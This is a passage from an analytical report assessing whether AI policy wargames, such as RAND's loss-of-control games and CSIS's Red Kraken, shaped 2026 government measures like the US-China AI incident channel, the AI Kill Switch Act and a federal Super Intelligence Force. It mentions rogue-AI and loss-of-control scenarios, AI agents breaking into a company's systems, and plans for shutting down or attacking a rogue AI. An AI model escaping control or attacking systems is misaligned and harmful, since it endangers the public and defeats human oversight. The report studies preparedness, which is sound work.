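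Section 1533 of the same act is a weaker candidate. It creates a team to assess the Pentagon's AI models and requires an assessment of the Pentagon's major AI systems by 2028, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). Players in Two Moonshots wanted independent testing, but mainly to check a company's claim during a crisis. The advocacy group ARI says in *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* that it helped the provision survive negotiations between the two chambers. This is ARI's own account, but no exercise organiser has made a comparable claim about either section.

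### The channel to Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*). Players in Robot Insurgency had wanted a back channel on rogue AI. RAND had published that finding eleven months earlier, so an official could have read it before the channel was announced.

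But governments have long set up direct lines after frightening events. Washington and Moscow created their hotline in 1963, the year after the Cuban missile crisis. Someone who had never heard of RAND could have proposed a direct line after agents from an American company broke into another company's systems. Senator Chris Van Hollen publicly called for urgent talks with China on AI safety guardrails and testing ahead of the September meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*. CNAS had also recommended diplomatic channels covering AGI, without running an exercise.

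The announced channel is also official and public, whereas the players wanted private contacts. Such contacts may exist too, but outsiders would not know about them. The exercise appears to have anticipated the channel, but no one has so far shown that it helped create it. An account from one of the negotiators could show whether it did.

### Bills on cybersecurity and shutdown

CSIS ended its account of Red Kraken by asking Congress to pass several cybersecurity measures. CSIS dates one of them, the Guaranteeing Universal Access to Cybersecurity Act, to June 2026, a month before the legislators played the game. It also wants a lasting renewal of the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which Congress had repeatedly extended for short periods. CSIS used the game to argue for measures that were already available, so the passage of either bill would not by itself show that the game produced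 it.

CSIS made one traceable suggestion. It says the PILLAR Act, which would extend cybersecurity grants to state and local governments, could include matching incentives for ports and transport authorities, and links this to problems that emerged during the exercise. If legislators who took part added those incentives to the bill and mentioned the exercise, that would count as adoption and come close to a documented link between the exercise and the bill.

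The AI Kill Switch Act resembles the plan that Robot Insurgency players wanted for shutting down machines. Its sponsors introduced it after the Hugging Face break-in, which gave legislators a real case to cite, so they did not need a fictional one. Common Dreams' *We Cannot Wait for Disaster to Strike* reports that a bipartisan group of other House members, led by Don Beyer, called the attack a turning point in a letter urging Congress to pass AI legislation.

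### Canada and Europe

Government bodies helped to organise the Canadian and European exercises, whose attendance is better documented than that of most American ones. This involvement gave the results a route into government, as it did at CISA. But the published accounts describe what participants wanted, and do not attribute any later change in a national plan to the sessions.

If the Canadian government adopted one of the workshop's unusual ideas, such as physical archives and training meant to help the country survive a rogue superintelligence, that would suggest the workshop influenced its planning. A plan that warned of sudden leaps in AI would be weaker evidence, because the Privy Council Office had already issued that warning in 2023.

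France helped found the international network of AI safety institutes in 2024, before officials played the FlowGPT exercise and asked for independent technical capacity. The exercise may have strengthened support for an AI safety institute, but it cannot explain why France joined the network. A French, German or Dutch rule on when an AI incident becomes a national crisis would be a clearer sign of influence, since the players found that they lacked one. RAND Europe and its partners published their report only in July 2026, and a government would probably need more than a few months to agree on such a rule.

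RAND's own centre ran 17 games in Europe or with European scenarios between October 2025 and February 2026, according to RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games*. European governments may therefore have encountered some of the same ideas in more than one exercise, which would make it harder to tell which exercise influenced their planning.

### Briefings, incidents and lobbying

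Officials can get nearly the same recommendations without taking part in an exercise. On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit that works on global risks, held a roundtable in the US Capitol with about 80 people, including Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu and experts from RAND. The policy options in the federation's *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) include four that players in RAND's exercises also asked for: independent testing of advanced AI, contingency plans for a loss of control, regular information from developers and closer work with allies.

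If a federal plan included those items in 2027, the game and the roundtable would explain it equally well. RAND's experts may also have described their exercises at the roundtable, so briefings can spread an exercise's influence as well as provide an alternative explanation for a plan. Lieu later signed Beyer's letter, but by then he had heard a good deal about AI from many people, and the letter cited the attack on Hugging Face.

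The September 2026 alarm in Congress had another immediate cause. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* attributes it to Jacob Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic that month and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. One adviser told the Hindustan Times that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before. This one adviser's impression suggests that the exercises had not reached many members of Congress, although the roundtable is a counterexample.

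AI companies also run their own scenarios. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others have rehearsed an AI attack on banks, communications or power, and that their planning covers how to educate Congress afterwards. The companies have an interest in what Congress concludes. A proposal that reached an agency after such an attack might come from a company's rehearsal rather than a think tank's.

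Lawson (2026), in *The Day After 2*, considers this an old routine. He argues that cybersecurity advocates have spent thirty years presenting a catastrophe as inevitable and assuming that only its aftermath, or fear of the scenario, will make Washington act. The press then treats the scenario as evidence of the threat. Lawson is criticizing the companies, but the period he describes began around when RAND ran its Gulf exercise on information warfare for the Pentagon.

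Lawson's criticism suggests an effect that the four grades can miss. An exercise might worry officials without giving them a particular proposal, and that worry might later help a bill someone else had written. But he also calls the script a failure, and if he is right, thirty years of frightening scenarios had limited effect in Washington. Real incidents seem to have done more in 2026. The exercises may still have helped some officials understand those incidents faster, as RAND hoped, but nobody has measured this.

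### What the government did from October 2026

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and three other officials. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), it will review how agencies learn about AI breaches and failures and recommend ways to improve the government's response, including under powers agencies already have. Its report is due within 120 days. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that by mid-October the force had begun work and told AI companies to report incidents.

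This is much closer to the response planning RAND's players wanted than anything the government had announced before. The timing again suggests other causes, since the force followed a summer of incidents and an agreement between Trump and the AI companies. No official appears to have linked the force to an exercise.

The task force's membership may also limit what it learns from earlier exercises. Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, found that CISA was not a member, and experts told him this could hamper the group's work with operators of critical infrastructure. In 2024, CISA used exercises to learn how government and companies should share information about AI incidents. CISA did help write the October practices for developers, so its experience still informs some federal guidance.

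By the end of November, no US agency appeared to have announced that it was running or commissioning an exercise on AGI. Agencies were still promoting ordinary exercises. On 30 November, CISA warned that attackers were using AI agents against federal agencies and infrastructure, and urged organisations to rehearse their response plans regularly, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Warns of Agentic AI-Fueled Cyberattacks Against Federal Agencies*. CISA based this advice on attacks it had observed and responded to.

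RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma, 2026) appeared on 16 November, too late to have influenced any of the measures above. The games behind RAND's reports could have had an effect sooner, because players could have taken ideas back to their offices at any point. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios*, for example, draws on games from June 2025 to February 2026.

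### Influence that outsiders cannot see

The lack of documented links is weak evidence that the exercises had no effect. Many sessions are closed, and some follow the Chatham House Rule. A deputy secretary might change a classified plan the week after an exercise, and the public would see neither the plan nor the reason for the change. A year later, the official might not remember whether the idea came from the exercise, a briefing or a colleague.

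Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that the White House was also developing undisclosed safety measures with companies. Outsiders cannot compare those measures with the players' requests. The government introduced a voluntary security review of advanced models that month, but the Straits Times described its parameters as unclear, so it is hard to tell how far the review provides the independent testing that players in Two Moonshots wanted.

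The Pentagon itself may have trouble tracing how wargames influence its policy. ARI says that the department has no common framework for turning wargame lessons into policy, and that many games in its central database are only partly documented. ARI also credits wargames held before the Second World War with steering the Navy away from a plan to push straight across the Pacific. People can examine that claim now because the war plans are no longer secret, but evidence about today's exercises could take just as long to emerge.

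Secrecy doesn't make hidden influence likely, though, because a forgotten exercise and one that changed a plan could both leave no public trace. The lack of a public mention is almost no evidence either way when the plan is classified. But NIST listed the sources of its October practices and had no obvious reason to hide a think tank exercise, so the omission counts somewhat against a major role for RAND.

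RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers sessions up to April 2026, whose players included former federal officials, and it still recommends new playbooks and clearer authority. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in January 2026 that the US government had yet to develop robust contingency plans for future AI systems. Both suggest that no well-known plan existed by then, but former officials and outside experts would not necessarily know about a secret one.

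Organisers could collect better evidence without identifying anyone. Six months after a session, RAND could ask each player whether their office had changed a plan, which part had changed, and whether the office was already discussing the idea before the session. An independent researcher could interview those who said yes and publish only the totals. The answers would depend on memory and goodwill, but they would be much better evidence than comparing public documents and dates.

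The Pentagon committee's report to Congress and the Super Intelligence Force's report to the President, both due in early 2027, may also provide evidence. A recommendation to test AI models or prepare for incidents would reveal little about the exercises' influence, because so many people were already making it. Rules of engagement for attacking a rogue AI, which players in Robot Insurgency asked for, would be much more distinctive. So would a list of data centres that must stay on so that defenders have computing power, which would resolve a conflict between two of the players' other requests.
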